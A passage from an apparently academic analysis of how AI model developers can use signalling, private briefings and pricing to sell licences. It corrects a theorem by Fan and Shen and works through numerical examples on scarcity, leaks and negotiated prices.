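The same problem arises whenever a developer limits access. An exclusive licence makes a model scarce by contract, even though the developer could copy it at little cost. An insurer, for example, might pay extra to keep the model from its rivals. The model's worth to one customer then depends on who else has it, a possibility that Fan and Shen rule out, as do Dughmi and Xu. Access can also be physically limited. If a new model needs more chips than the developer has, the developer can't serve everyone who would pay the posted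 price. Telling some of these customers that the model isn't worth the money will fail if they can run it on their own tasks. The developer would do better to tell them that it has run out of capacity, or to enforce the limit with a waiting list.

Scarcity may also stop customers from checking at all. *Buying Frenzies and Seller-Induced Excess Demand* (DeGraba, 1995) explains why a monopolist might choose to sell fewer units than it has customers. Customers would rather wait until they know what the good is worth to them, but anyone who waits will find none left, so they buy uninformed. The monopolist prefers this because uninformed customers differ less in what they will pay.

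The effect can be large in the uniform example. If three customers each value a model at q and the developer can serve all of them, they test it before buying. The best price is then 0.5, which earns 0.25 from each customer, or 0.75 in total. If the developer instead offers only two places at a price just under 0.5, a customer who expects the other two to rush to buy gains nothing by waiting to test. Both places sell immediately to customers relying on the model's expected quality, and the developer earns about 1 in total.

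## Several customers who buy on expectations: when steering scarce access to the best match pays

Customers who can test a model ignore advice that contradicts their tests, but those who sign before testing have little to go on except what the developer tells them. A developer with one licence to sell to such customers might therefore recommend each model to whichever of them would get the most out of it, and charge more because the match is better. Fan and Shen state in Theorem 5 that the seller gains from doing this, and it is their only result in which designing information benefits the seller.

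The theorem is wrong as stated. Its revenue figure is a correct upper limit, but in many markets no scheme with a single posted price reaches it, and in some no scheme earns more than disclosing nothing. The counterexample, proofs and other worked cases below correct and extend Fan and Shen's papers and don't appear in them.

### An insurer, a broker and one licence

Suppose two firms want the only licence for a claims-processing model. An insurer would use it to settle claims, so a model of quality q is worth q to the insurer. A broker would use it mainly to sort incoming mail, which even a weak model does passably, so the model is worth 0.25 + 0.5q to the broker. Quality is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. The model is worth more to the broker if q is below 0.5 and more to the insurer if q is above 0.5.

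If the developer says nothing, both firms expect the licence to be worth 0.5, so the developer charges 0.5 and always sells. Fan and Shen show more generally (Proposition 2) that the best price without messages is the highest of the customers' average values, max_i E[v_i(q)].

Theorem 5 instead has the seller recommend the item to whoever values it most at its true quality, and charge everyone E[max_i v_i(q)]. (The theorem is stated for "ex-post rational buyers", but this is a slip, since the proof and the surrounding section are about ex-interim ones.) In the example, half of all models go to the broker, which values them at 0.375 on average, and the other half go to the insurer, which values them at 0.75 on average. The price is therefore 0.5625, and if the licence always sold, the developer would earn 12.5 percent more than by disclosing nothing.

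But the broker does the opposite of what the developer recommends. When it hears "buy", it knows that the quality is below 0.5, so it expects the licence to be worth 0.375 and refuses to pay 0.5625. When it hears "do not buy", it knows that the quality is above 0.5, so it expects the licence to be worth 0.625 and wants to buy it. The insurer follows the recommendations it receives, so the licence sells only when quality is above 0.5, and revenue is about 0.28.

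Changing the price doesn't fix the scheme. To get the broker to accept the developer's recommendations, the developer would have to cut the price to 0.375, and the insurer would then get all the best models for less than it is willing to pay.

| What the developer does | Price | Chance of a sale | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says nothing | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Recommends the best match, at the theorem's price | 0.5625 | 0.5 | 0.28 |
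| Recommends the best match, at a price the broker accepts | 0.375 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Publishes everything, at the best single price | 0.375 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Recommends models above 0.125, to the insurer only | 0.5625 | 0.875 | 0.49 |

The last row shows the most the developer can earn at a price of 0.5625. That figure ignores the broker, and it is still slightly less than the developer earns by disclosing nothing.

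### Adding up conditions that must hold separately

Fan and Shen get their upper limit by applying the first half of obedience, as in the one-customer case, to every customer i:

p × E[π(q, s_i)] ≤ E[π(q, s_i) × v_i(q)].

Adding these inequalities over all customers gives

p × E[Σ π(q, s_i)] ≤ E[Σ π(q, s_i) × v_i(q)] ≤ E[max_i v_i(q)].

The left-hand side is again the developer's revenue. The last step holds because the models' total value is highest when each goes to its best match. This is Proposition 7, which is correct.

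The mistake is in the proof that the developer can reach the limit. Fan and Shen show that their scheme satisfies the added-up inequality at a price of E[max_i v_i(q)] and conclude that the scheme is obedient. But the added-up inequality can hold even when one of the inequalities that make it up fails. In the example, the insurer would gain 0.09375 on average by following its recommendations, and the broker would lose the same amount. The total is zero, so the added-up inequality holds, but the broker has no reason to follow recommendations that leave it with an average loss.

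Bergemann and Morris (2019), in *Information Design*, a survey of how a designer can influence several players through information, define obedience as a separate condition for each player and each recommended action. Fan and Shen's own optimization problem has the separate conditions too, marked "for all i". Only the proof of Theorem 5 drops them. (The proof also checks the second half of obedience, for customers who hear "do not buy". That half would follow if the first half held for each customer.)

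The added-up inequality shows when the theorem's scheme works. At the theorem's price, the customers together pay exactly what the models are worth to them, so their expected gains and losses cancel out. Since no customer can expect a loss, none can expect a gain. Every customer that is ever told to buy must therefore value the models recommended to it at the same average, E[max_i v_i(q)].

This condition is hard to meet when all values rise with one quality. For example, the insurer's and the broker's values cross once, at a quality of 0.5, where both equal 0.5. Every model that goes to the insurer is worth more than 0.5 to it, and every model that goes to the broker is worth less than 0.5 to it, so the two averages can't be equal. The theorem's scheme fails for the same reason with any two strictly rising values that cross once.

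### Straight-line values never reward steering

Another scheme might still earn more than disclosing nothing, but not when the customers are like the insurer and the broker, whose values are linear in quality.

Suppose that a model of quality q is worth a_i + b_i × q to customer i, where b_i is positive. The average value of the recommended models to this customer then depends only on their average quality. At a price of p, the customer follows a "buy" recommendation if that average quality is at least (p − a_i)/b_i. Customers who can check quality apply the same cutoff, v_i⁻¹(p), to each model, but when customers buy on expectations, some recommended models can fall below it.

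In any scheme whose "buy" recommendations the customers follow, the models recommended to each customer have an average quality at or above that customer's cutoff, and so at or above the lowest customer's cutoff. The average quality of all the recommended models together is therefore also at or above the lowest cutoff. The developer could recommend all of them to the customer with that cutoff, who would buy every time. Revenue would be the same, because the price and the number of sales would be the same.

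So the developer never needs more than one customer, and with one customer it can't earn more than that customer's average value. It earns the highest of these averages by disclosing nothing.

At a price of 0.4, for example, the insurer needs an average quality of 0.4 and the broker needs 0.3. The broker would therefore accept any group of models whose average quality is high enough for the insurer. Selling to the broker alone can never bring in more than 0.5.

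The proof doesn't depend on how quality is distributed or on how many customers there are. It also uses only the first half of obedience, so barring uninvited purchases wouldn't raise revenue here, although it made obedience possible with customers who can check. The customers' values don't have to be straight-line functions of quality in its original units. If they are all straight-line functions of the same curved function of those units, such as the share of claims that a model settles without help, the developer can define quality as that share.

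Steering therefore never pays when a model can only be good or bad and every customer prefers a good one. The result applies because any two points lie on a straight line. For steering to pay, customers must be able to disagree about how much better a middling model is than a bad one.

With several ex-interim buyers, the best signaling scheme earns at least as much as disclosing nothing, because a developer can always match that revenue by recommending every model to the customer with the highest average value. Fan and Shen correctly write "no less than" at first in their summary, but they then write "more", and they write in their abstract that signaling "will generate more revenue".

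### A routine job and a difficult one

Steering can pay if customers' values rise at different levels of model quality. Suppose that a model is equally likely to be poor, decent or excellent. A travel insurer has simple claims that any decent model can handle, so it values poor, decent and excellent models at 0, 2 and 2. A marine insurer has complicated claims that only an excellent model can handle, so it values them at 0, 0 and 4.

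A model is worth 4/3 on average to each insurer, so the developer earns 4/3 without messages. Suppose instead that the developer charges 2, recommends decent models to the travel insurer, and recommends both excellent and poor ones to the marine insurer. A decent model is worth 2 to the travel insurer. The models recommended to the marine insurer are excellent half the time and useless half the time, so they are also worth 2 on average. Both insurers are just willing to buy, so the licence always sells and revenue is 2.

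Neither insurer wants to buy against the developer's advice. The travel insurer is told "do not buy" when the model is poor or excellent, so it expects the model to be worth 1. The marine insurer is told "do not buy" when the model is decent, and a decent model is worth nothing to it. So Theorem 5's formula is exactly right here, since the higher of the two insurers' values is 0, 2 or 4, and the average is 2.

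The gain doesn't depend on the values being flat in places, which Fan and Shen rule out by assuming that values strictly rise with quality. With the strictly rising values (0, 2, 2.1) and (0, 0.1, 4), the same scheme still earns 2, compared with about 1.37 for disclosing nothing.

The previous proof fails here because average quality no longer determines what a group of models is worth. The marine insurer values an even chance of a poor or an excellent model more than a guaranteed decent one, and the travel insurer values it less. The developer therefore sells the gamble to the marine insurer and the decent model to the travel insurer.

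The gamble works only if the marine insurer can't see which model it is getting. If the developer published everything, or if the marine insurer could run its own tests before paying, the poor models would go unsold and revenue at a price of 2 would fall back to 4/3. The developer profits by telling the marine insurer that the model isn't decent, while hiding whether it is excellent or poor.

The developer's gain depends on how well the two values balance. The next table varies only how much an excellent model is worth to the marine insurer.

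| Worth of an excellent model to the marine insurer | Revenue without messages | Fan and Shen's limit | Best revenue at a single price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.33 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| 4 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1.67 | 2.33 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | 2.67 | 2 |

When an excellent model is worth 3 to the marine insurer, the developer can still charge 2, but it can pass off only half of the poor models as excellent. Once that value exceeds 4, the travel insurer limits the price because it never pays more than 2. The developer must then either keep the price at 2 or sell only to the marine insurer. When the value reaches 6, the two options earn the same, and neither earns more than disclosing nothing.

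The developer doesn't need to keep its advice to one insurer secret from the other. In their companion paper on individual prices, Fan and Shen point out that the seller can send everyone the full list of recommendations, because a buyer's value doesn't depend on what the other buyers are like and the seller asks at most one buyer to buy. If the marine insurer hears that the developer has recommended the model to the travel insurer, it learns that the model is decent, which it would have worked out from its own "do not buy" anyway.

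### Models with different strengths

A developer can profit from steering more easily when customers disagree about which model is better. Suppose a developer's tests reveal which of two equally likely profiles a model has. In the first, the model is good at judging photographs of damage and weak on long documents, and the second is the reverse. A car insurer values the first profile at 1 and the second at 0.2, and a health insurer values the first at 0.2 and the second at 1.

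Without messages, both insurers expect the model to be worth 0.6 to them, and the developer earns 0.6. If the developer charges 1 and recommends each model to the insurer it suits, the licence always sells and revenue is 1. Both insurers follow the advice, because an insurer told "do not buy" knows the model is worth only 0.2 to it. Theorem 5's formula again gives the correct revenue, although Fan and Shen's assumptions exclude this case.

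Under this scheme, the developer can publish the full test profile and each insurer can check it, because the insurer that buys always gets a model worth the price of 1. The scheme is selective only in that the developer sells to one customer at a time.

Being chosen is good news for an insurer here, because it raises the insurer's estimate from 0.6 to 1. It was bad news for the broker in the first example, because the developer recommended only weak models to it. *The Winner's Bliss in Common-Value Auctions under Horizontal Differentiation* (Chen, Nguyen and Shum, 2026) studies the same contrast in auctions. In one example, a cosmetics brand and a beer brand bid to advertise to an internet user whose gender neither knows for sure. If the cosmetics brand wins, it can infer that the beer brand also saw signs that the user was a woman. This is the "winner's bliss" of the title, as opposed to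 the usual winner's curse, where winning suggests that rivals had less favourable information.

In their auction, though, disclosure hurts the seller when the bidders' tastes are opposed. Each bidder values the object at 1 in one state and 0 in the other. If the two bidders are as likely to agree as to disagree about which state is good, revealing the state cuts average revenue from about 0.42 to 0.25. Disclosure raises revenue only if the probability that they agree is above 3/4. It can lower revenue because bidders who know the state also know who wants the object, and a bidder may then have nobody to bid against. Chen and colleagues identify this as the allocation effect that Board (2009) describes in *Revealing information in auctions*.

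The developer's gain therefore depends on posting a price. Suppose it instead auctioned the licence to the car and health insurers with rising bids. Without knowing the profile, both would bid up to 0.6. If the developer published the profile, the insurer that the model didn't suit would drop out at 0.2, and the other would win at that price. Publishing therefore lowers revenue from 0.6 to 0.2 in an auction, whereas it raises revenue from 0.6 to 1 with a posted price.

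Benchmark scores give some evidence on whether AI models differ mainly in overall quality or in their particular strengths. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that a single factor accounts for 79.4 percent of the variance in frontier models' scores. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) also finds that one capability number per model predicts scores well, but it cites an analysis by Burnham that found a second pattern, common in Claude models, of strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

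Steering can still pay when the model's value differs only slightly between customers. Suppose the licence is worth 0.5 on average to each of two customers, with a standard deviation of 0.2. A quality that both value equally accounts for 79.4 percent of the variance. The rest comes from fit, which adds about 0.09 to the licence's value for one customer and subtracts the same amount for the other. Each customer is equally likely to be the better fit. If the developer says only which customer the model suits better, that customer expects the licence to be worth 0.59. The developer can charge 0.59 and always sell, earning 18 percent more than it would by saying nothing.

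This also reaches Fan and Shen's limit, so no scheme does better. The developer should disclose the model's fit but not its overall quality, because disclosing both would lose sales of weaker models. The 18 percent is only illustrative, since benchmark scores aren't customers' values and some of the remaining 20.6 percent of the variance may be noise in the tests.

### Letting the price change with the message

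The seller can't steer the insurer and the broker at a single price because the insurer values the models that suit it twice as much as the broker values the models that suit the broker. The obvious fix is to charge them different prices. Castiglioni and colleagues allow this in their model, where the seller commits in advance to a signalling scheme and to a rule that sets each buyer's price according to the message that buyer receives. Each buyer already knows their message, so they learn nothing more from the price.

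Suppose the developer charges the insurer 0.75 when recommending a model above 0.5, and charges the broker 0.375 when recommending one below 0.5. Each customer pays what it expects the licence to be worth. The licence always sells, and average revenue is (0.75 + 0.375)/2 = 0.5625, which matches Theorem 5.

The price must depend on the message as well as the customer. If the broker could always buy at 0.375, it would try to buy even after hearing "do not buy", because it would then expect the licence to be worth 0.625. The developer must either refuse to sell to the broker after that message, as in Fan and Shen's companion paper, or quote it a price above 0.625.

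In this example, the developer can even charge both firms the same price. The only change from the failed scheme is that the price now depends on the grade. The developer announces grade A if the model's quality is above 0.5 and grade B if it is below, and charges 0.75 for a grade A licence and 0.375 for a grade B licence. A grade A licence is worth 0.75 to the insurer and 0.625 to the broker, so only the insurer buys. A grade B licence is worth 0.25 to the insurer and 0.375 to the broker, so only the broker buys.

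The same method reaches E[max_i v_i(q)] for any set of values. The developer recommends each model to its best match, charges that customer the average value it places on the models recommended to it, and makes no offer to the others. As with a single customer, varying the price can't raise revenue above this limit. Theorem 5 therefore gives the correct revenue for a developer that can vary its price, but not for one with a single posted price.

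Bergemann and Pesendorfer (2001), in *Information structures in optimal auctions*, earlier found a similar arrangement in a different setting, where the seller decides how accurately bidders learn their own private valuations. They show that the seller should give different bidders different information, and that it can sell through a sequence of exclusive take-it-or-leave-it offers.

Varying the price makes the developer's advice harder to trust. With the travel and marine insurers, the developer earned 2 whichever one it recommended the model to, so it had no reason to misreport the results. With graded prices, a developer that finds its model is grade B would rather call it grade A, because it would earn 0.75 instead of 0.375. The extra revenue from the insurer and the broker therefore depends on a commitment that the developer didn't need to make with the travel and marine insurers.

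## Selling access to everyone: price lists, negotiated prices and private briefings

Steering raised the developer's revenue only because it had a single licence to sell, so serving one insurer meant turning away another. The car and health insurers each expected the model to be worth 0.6, and the developer earned 1 by recommending each model to the insurer it suited. A good match matters much less when the developer can sell access to both. It can then charge each insurer 0.6, disclose nothing and earn 1.2. With the travel and marine insurers, revenue rises from 2 to 2.67 in the same way.

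Disclosure can still raise revenue when access is unlimited, but for different reasons. The worked cases below are new calculations unless credited to a paper.

### The most that customers will pay in total

Suppose that access is worth v_i(q) to customer i, that this is never negative, and that every customer buys on expectations. The one-customer argument then applies to each of them separately. No customer pays more on average than access is worth to it, so the developer can't collect more than E[v_i(q)] from customer i. Adding up over n customers gives

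total revenue ≤ E[v_1(q)] + E[v_2(q)] + … + E[v_n(q)].

The developer reaches this limit by disclosing nothing and charging each customer a separately negotiated price equal to that customer's average value. At these prices, every customer buys every time. No signalling scheme can do better, because the limit applies to any prices and any messages, public or private.

The developer has to know what each customer expects to gain, be free to charge customers different amounts, and stop those who pay little from reselling access to those who pay more. For a single model, then, disclosure can raise profit only if prices are uniform, serving customers is costly, or customers know something about their own needs that the developer doesn't.

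### One list price for a bank and a retailer

Suppose quality q is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and a bank values access at q while a retailer values it at 0.6q. On average, access is worth 0.5 to the bank and 0.3 to the retailer, so negotiated prices would bring in 0.8. With one list price and no disclosure, the developer can charge 0.5 and sell only to the bank, earning 0.5, or charge 0.3 and sell to both, earning 0.6.

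The developer can improve on this by briefing the retailer privately. At a price p between 0.3 and 0.5, the bank buys without being told anything. The retailer buys only if the models recommended to it have an average quality of at least p/0.6. If the developer recommends every model above some cutoff t, their average quality is (1 + t)/2, so the lowest cutoff that works is t = p/0.3 − 1. The retailer then buys with probability 2 − p/0.3, and total revenue is

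p + p × (2 − p/0.3) = 3p − p²/0.3.

Revenue peaks at 0.675, with a price of 0.45 and a cutoff of 0.5. The bank always buys, and the retailer buys half the time. A retailer told "do not buy" expects access to be worth only 0.15, so it doesn't buy. Above a price of 0.5, the bank also needs persuading, and revenue keeps falling.

The private message works like a hidden discount. Both customers pay 0.45, but the bank gets models with an average quality of 0.5 and the retailer gets models with an average quality of 0.75, so the bank pays 0.9 per unit of quality and the retailer pays 0.6. *Persuading Customers to Buy Early* finds a similar effect in a model where the seller knows more than its customers about whether a product will be available. When everyone faces the same posted price, giving all customers the same information has limited value, but personalised information has significant value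 and works much like personalised pricing.

The developer's gain depends on how much the customers differ. In the next table, the bank's value stays at q and the retailer's varies.

| Retailer's value | No disclosure, one price | Private message, one price | Negotiated prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4q | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| 0.5q | 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.75 |
| 0.6q | 0.6 | 0.675 | 0.8 |
| 0.8q | 0.8 | 0.875 | 0.9 |
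| q | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the first row, the retailer values access so little that the developer earns most by charging 0.5 and not selling to it. In the last row, the customers are identical, so with a single price the developer already collects all they would pay. Private messages raise revenue by at most 12.5 percent in these cases. Where negotiated prices earn more than a single price, private messages never make up the whole difference, so a developer that can negotiate should do that instead.

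These figures also assume that neither customer can test the model before paying. If both could, messages would have no effect, and the developer could earn at most 0.375 with a single price, by charging 0.375.

### When the bank hears what the retailer was told

The bank buys at 0.45 because it knows only the model's average quality. If it learns that the developer advised the retailer against buying, it knows that quality is below 0.5 and expects access to be worth 0.25, so it refuses to buy too. Sales to the bank fall by half, and revenue drops from 0.675 to 0.45. The developer could have earned 0.6 by charging 0.3 and saying nothing.

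The leak raises the bank's average gain from 0.05 to 0.15, because the bank then buys only models of average quality 0.75. The retailer breaks even either way, so a small payment would be enough to get it to talk. Even that may be unnecessary, since the bank can learn the same thing by waiting to see whether the retailer buys. A developer that relies on private briefings would therefore want to close both deals at the same time and keep its customer list confidential.

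A leak from the bank to the retailer is harmless. The developer always wants the bank to buy, so the retailer learns nothing from what the bank was told.

When both customers hear every message, disclosure can't raise the developer's revenue. Suppose a public message leaves them expecting a quality of m. The bank will pay at most m and the retailer at most 0.6m. With a single price, the developer can collect at most m by selling only to the bank, or 1.2m by selling to both. Since m must average 0.5, average revenue can't exceed 0.6, which the developer already earns by disclosing nothing. The same limit applies if the developer changes the list price after each public message.

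In between, the developer might think that the message will leak with some probability. If it keeps the price at 0.45, a one in three chance of a leak wipes out the whole gain from the briefing, because revenue averages exactly 0.6. It can adapt by charging less and recommending more models to the retailer. At a price of 0.375, it recommends every model above 0.25 and earns 0.625. As a leak becomes more likely, the best price falls towards 0.3 and the briefing tells the retailer less and less. (This assumes that the chance of a leak doesn't depend on the test results. If bad news travelled faster, the bank could learn something from hearing nothing.)

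### The theory of private and public messages

Arieli and Babichenko (2019), in *Private Bayesian persuasion*, study a sender who wants a group of receivers to adopt a product and can send each a different message. In their basic setting, the product is either good or bad, and one receiver's choice doesn't affect another's payoff. The sender's payoff can depend in complicated ways on who adopts. If each extra adopter is worth more to the sender when others have adopted too, the sender's best policy is to make positive recommendations coincide as often as possible.

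The policy gives each receiver a persuasion level, which is the highest probability with which the sender can recommend a bad product, relative to a good one, and still have the receiver follow the recommendation. For the firm in the insurance example this was 2/7. The sender recommends a good product to everyone. When it recommends a bad one, it always includes the most easily persuaded receivers, and it includes others less often the more sceptical they are.

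This kind of policy is fragile. Every buyer hears "buy" when the product is good, so a single leaked "do not buy" proves that it is bad. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) gives an example with three buyers whose persuasion levels are 1, 0.5 and 0.001. When the product is bad, the seller's average payoff is about 0.9 if all messages stay private, but about 0.002 if the most sceptical buyer's message becomes public. The payoff falls this far because that buyer, who adds almost nothing to sales, nearly always hears "do not buy".

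One remedy is to always advise that buyer against buying, so that its message carries no information. If one randomly chosen buyer makes its message public, this guarantees the seller about two thirds of the payoff it would get with no leaks. Another remedy is to advise some buyers at random against a good product, so that a leaked "do not buy" no longer proves the product is bad. In the example, the seller can then still earn about 0.22 on a bad product after any one leak.

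How much of its payoff a developer loses by guarding against more leaks depends on how sales combine. Haghtalab and colleagues show that if sales reinforce each other, guarding against k leaks can shrink the payoff by a factor that doubles with each extra leak. In some cases, private messages are no better than public ones once the number of leaks is proportional to the logarithm of the number of receivers. If revenue adds up across customers, as it roughly does for a developer selling access at a list price, the factor grows only in proportion to k.

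Private messages are also easier to design when a developer's total revenue is the sum of its revenue from each customer. The developer can then work out the best message for each customer separately, as in the bank and retailer example. It can't do this with public messages because each one affects every customer. Dughmi and Xu prove that even when the sender's payoff is a sum of this kind, finding a public scheme within any constant factor of the best one is NP-hard, which means computer scientists believe no fast general method exists. They also give an example in which the advantage of private messages keeps growing with the size of the problem.

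Badanidiyuru, Bhawalkar and Xu (2017), in *Targeting and Signaling in Ad Auctions*, show that private messages can outperform public ones by an arbitrarily large factor in an auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid. But a bidder in such an auction has to consider what the others know. In one of their examples, an advertising slot is equally likely to be worth 1 to the first bidder and 2 to the second, or 7 to both. If only the second bidder knows which, the first shouldn't bid its average value of 4, because it would win only when the slot is worth 1 to it. A customer buying unlimited access at a posted price doesn't face this problem, because it gets access whether or not a better-informed customer also buys. A briefing given to another customer affects it only if the information leaks.

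### Serving costs and negotiated prices

When prices are negotiated, disclosure is useless only if customers are cheap to serve. Suppose each customer costs 0.3 to serve. If the developer discloses nothing and negotiates, it makes 0.2 from the bank and nothing from the retailer, whose average value just covers the cost.

As with a single customer, the developer earns more by recommending only models worth more than they cost to run. The bank again pays 0.65 for models above 0.3, for a profit of 0.245. The retailer pays 0.45 for models above 0.5, which adds 0.075, for a total profit of 0.32.

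At these prices, a leak still cuts total profit to 0.25. If the bank learns that the developer advised the retailer against buying, it expects a quality of at most 0.4 and won't pay 0.65. The developer can avoid this loss by making the bank's price depend on the message, charging 0.75 when it recommends the model to both customers and 0.4 when it recommends the model only to the bank. Profit then returns to 0.32, even if the developer publishes all its recommendations. With list prices, the developer needs private messages because the price can't adjust.

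Under either arrangement, the bank learns that the model is worth serving but not exactly how good it is. Saak (2008), in *The Value of Private Information in Monopoly*, reaches a related conclusion for a monopolist whose customers differ in taste and for whom each additional customer costs more to serve than the last. Under plausible conditions, the monopolist wants its paying customers to be well informed as a group but to know little about their individual tastes.

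### Customers the developer can't tell apart

So far, the developer has known which customer is the bank. Suppose instead that it can't tell which of two firms values access at q and which at 0.6q. It could let each firm choose between buying without a briefing and buying with the retailer's briefing. The bank would choose the briefing for the same reason that it would pay for a leak, and revenue would again be 0.45.

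No menu of briefings and prices can raise more than 0.6, the revenue from charging both customers 0.3 and disclosing nothing. Let Q be the average quality the retailer gets from its option, counting quality as zero when it doesn't buy, and let T be its average payment. The bank could choose the retailer's option and gain Q − T on average, so its own option must give it at least that much. Since access is worth 0.5 to the bank on average, the bank pays at most 0.5 − (Q − T), and total revenue is at most 0.5 − Q + 2T. The retailer never pays more than access is worth to it, so T is at most 0.6Q, and total revenue is at most 0.5 + 0.2Q. Q can't exceed 0.5, so total revenue can't exceed 0.6.

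*How Information Design Shapes Optimal Selling Mechanisms* (Pham, 2024) gives a test for when a menu does help. In the version with two types of customer, the type that values the product more is usually willing to pay more. The test takes the news the seller would disclose if it could see what each customer learned, and checks whether that news can reverse the order, so that the keener type after bad news is willing to pay less than the other type after good news. If so, the seller should offer different combinations of price and information. Otherwise, one price and one disclosure for everybody are best. A seller that could see what the bank and the retailer learned would disclose nothing, so no reversal occurs.

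Pham's examples are travel sites such as Hotwire, which sell some hotel rooms at a discount without naming the hotel, and services such as Spotify, which give every user the same free trial and subscription price. Pham also cites a 2017 result by Kolotilin and colleagues. If the sender controls only the information, the receiver has two options, and payoffs are linear, the sender gains nothing by offering different information to different types of receiver.

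### Customers with different needs

Disclosure is more valuable when customers want different things from the model. Suppose a model is strong at coding with probability 0.75 and otherwise strong at customer support. A customer is equally likely to need either one. The customer knows which one it needs, but the developer doesn't. Access is worth 1 to the customer if the model is strong at what the customer needs, and 0 if it isn't.

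If the developer says nothing, a customer who needs coding expects access to be worth 0.75, and one who needs support expects it to be worth 0.25. At a price of 0.75, half of all customers buy, and the developer earns an average of 0.375 per customer. At a price of 0.25, everyone buys, but the developer earns only 0.25 per customer.

If the developer publishes the model's strength and charges 1, exactly the customers who need that strength buy. Whichever strength the model has, half of all customers need it, so revenue is 0.5 per customer. No other way of selling could earn more, because access is worth 0.5 per customer on average.

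The developer benefits from publishing the model's strength only if it also raises its price. If it kept charging 0.75, it would still sell to half of its customers and earn 0.375. Publishing would change only who gets access in the quarter of cases where the model is better at support.

A developer that could see each customer's need would also earn 0.5 without disclosing anything, by negotiating prices of 0.75 with coding customers and 0.25 with support customers. If the developer publishes the model's strength, it doesn't need to know each customer's need, because customers can judge for themselves whether the model suits them. It also doesn't need private briefings, so customers can freely share what they know.

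The gain is largest when the customers' expectations differ but neither group is easy to ignore.

| Chance that the model is strong at coding | Revenue with no disclosure | Revenue with disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2/3 | 0.333 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.375 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.5 |

At 0.5, both groups expect the same value, so the developer can capture all of it with a single price and no disclosure. At 0.9, the developer loses little by selling only to coding customers.

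These results depend on a mismatched model being nearly useless. Suppose a mismatched model is worth 0.5 instead of 0, and the chance that the model is strong at coding is again 0.75. Without disclosure, support customers expect access to be worth 0.625, so the developer can charge that and sell to everyone. With full disclosure, it earns only 0.5, whether it charges 1 and sells to half the customers or charges 0.5 and sells to all of them. In this example, publishing the strength raises revenue only if a mismatch is worth less than a third of a match. This condition probably often fails for general-purpose models, since a model that is best at coding can usually answer support questions too.

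Ottaviani and Prat's case for publishing doesn't apply here because it requires information that is "affiliated" with the buyer's valuation, which roughly means that better news goes with higher value for every type of buyer. News about overall quality meets this requirement, but news that a model is better at coding than at support is good for some customers and bad for others.

A developer with several models on its price list has another reason to disclose. Suppose it offers two models, and a new customer gets a value of 1 from the model that suits it and 0.4 from the other, but has no idea which is which. Without advice, either model is worth 0.7 to the customer on average. If the developer can find out which model fits and recommends that one, it can charge 1 for either. Without the recommendation, the developer couldn't earn more than 0.7 even by negotiating prices, because the customer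 would choose the wrong model half the time.

Cai, Li and Wu analyse this problem in *Multi-Dimensional Screening with Endogenous Information Disclosure* (2025) for any number of products, when a customer wants only one and starts out uninformed. They prove that a seller that designs the information well can charge the same price for every product and still earn at least half of the highest possible revenue. With two different prices, it can earn at least three fifths. The seller should tell the customer enough to identify a product worth buying, but little about how much it is worth. The guarantee weakens gradually as customers learn more from other sources, such as independent benchmarks.

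### Letting each price follow its message

*Increasing revenue in Bayesian posted price auctions through signaling* (Castiglioni, Marchesi and colleagues, 2023) combines private needs with changing prices. As in the shorter 2022 version, the seller offers one item to buyers in a fixed order, at prices that depend on the messages they receive. Each buyer privately knows how much it values the item in each state. A state may be the item's quality or a description of its features.

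Their first example has one buyer, so scarcity plays no role. The item is high quality with probability 0.3. The buyer is equally likely to be cautious, valuing high quality at 0.75 and low quality at 0.25, or demanding, valuing them at 1 and 0. Without messages, the item is worth 0.4 to the cautious type and 0.3 to the demanding type, so the seller does best by charging 0.3 and selling to both.

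Suppose the seller sends a good message for every high-quality item and for 3/7 of low-quality ones, and a bad message otherwise. After the good message, the item is equally likely to be high or low quality, and both types of buyer value it at 0.5, so the seller charges that price and sells to both. After the bad message, the seller charges 0.25 and sells only to the cautious type, since the item is worth nothing to the other. The seller sends the good message 60 percent of the time, so revenue is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.35.

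The seller's 0.35 is also the most it could earn, because it is the average of 0.4 and 0.3, though Castiglioni and colleagues don't point this out. The seller chooses a message after which the two types agree, which lets it take everything from a buyer whose type it can't see. Almost all of the gain depends on changing the price with the message. With one price for both messages, the best scheme would earn about 0.302, barely more than saying nothing.

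### Why the price gives nothing away

A customer might infer the test results from the price. If the developer quoted the retailer 0.45 for good models and 0.2 for bad ones, the retailer would learn as much from the price as from a briefing. If the price depends only on the customer's own message, the customer can already predict it and so learns nothing from it.

Castiglioni and colleagues prove that the seller loses no revenue by pricing this way, even compared with prices that are partly random or depend on other buyers' messages. For any such arrangement, they treat each combination of message and price that a buyer might receive as a new message, which fixes the price. The new message includes any information that was in the price, so the buyer has the same beliefs, faces the same price and makes the same choices. The proof relies on the seller committing to its prices before it knows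 the results.

### Private messages when only one buyer can be served

The second example in the 2023 paper has two buyers, two equally likely states and one item. The first buyer values the item at 1 in state A with probability 1/3, and at 0 otherwise. The second buyer values it either at 0.5 in both states or at 1 in state B and 0 in state A, with equal probability.

The seller tells the first buyer the state and charges it 1. It tells the second buyer nothing and charges it 0.5. The first buyer buys the item one time in six and the second buys it the rest of the time, so revenue averages 7/12. No public scheme earns more than 1/2, because telling the second buyer the state would make its two types disagree about the value.

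Castiglioni and colleagues assume that buyers don't draw conclusions from the fact that the item is still for sale, and they leave open the case where buyers do. The assumption doesn't change the result here, because a second buyer who realized that the first had declined would raise its estimate of the probability of state B from 0.5 to 0.6 and would still pay 0.5.

Private messages do better in this example only because the item is scarce. Once informed, the first buyer buys half as often at twice the price, so the item is available to the second more often. If the seller could serve both, it could charge each 0.5 and disclose nothing. The first would buy a third of the time and the second would always buy, for revenue of 2/3. That equals the sum of their average values, so no message could raise revenue further.

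### How hard it is to find the best scheme

These examples are small enough to solve by hand, but Castiglioni and colleagues prove that the general problem is hard even with one buyer. Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no algorithm can get within a chosen error of the best revenue in time that grows only polynomially with both the problem's size and the precision required.

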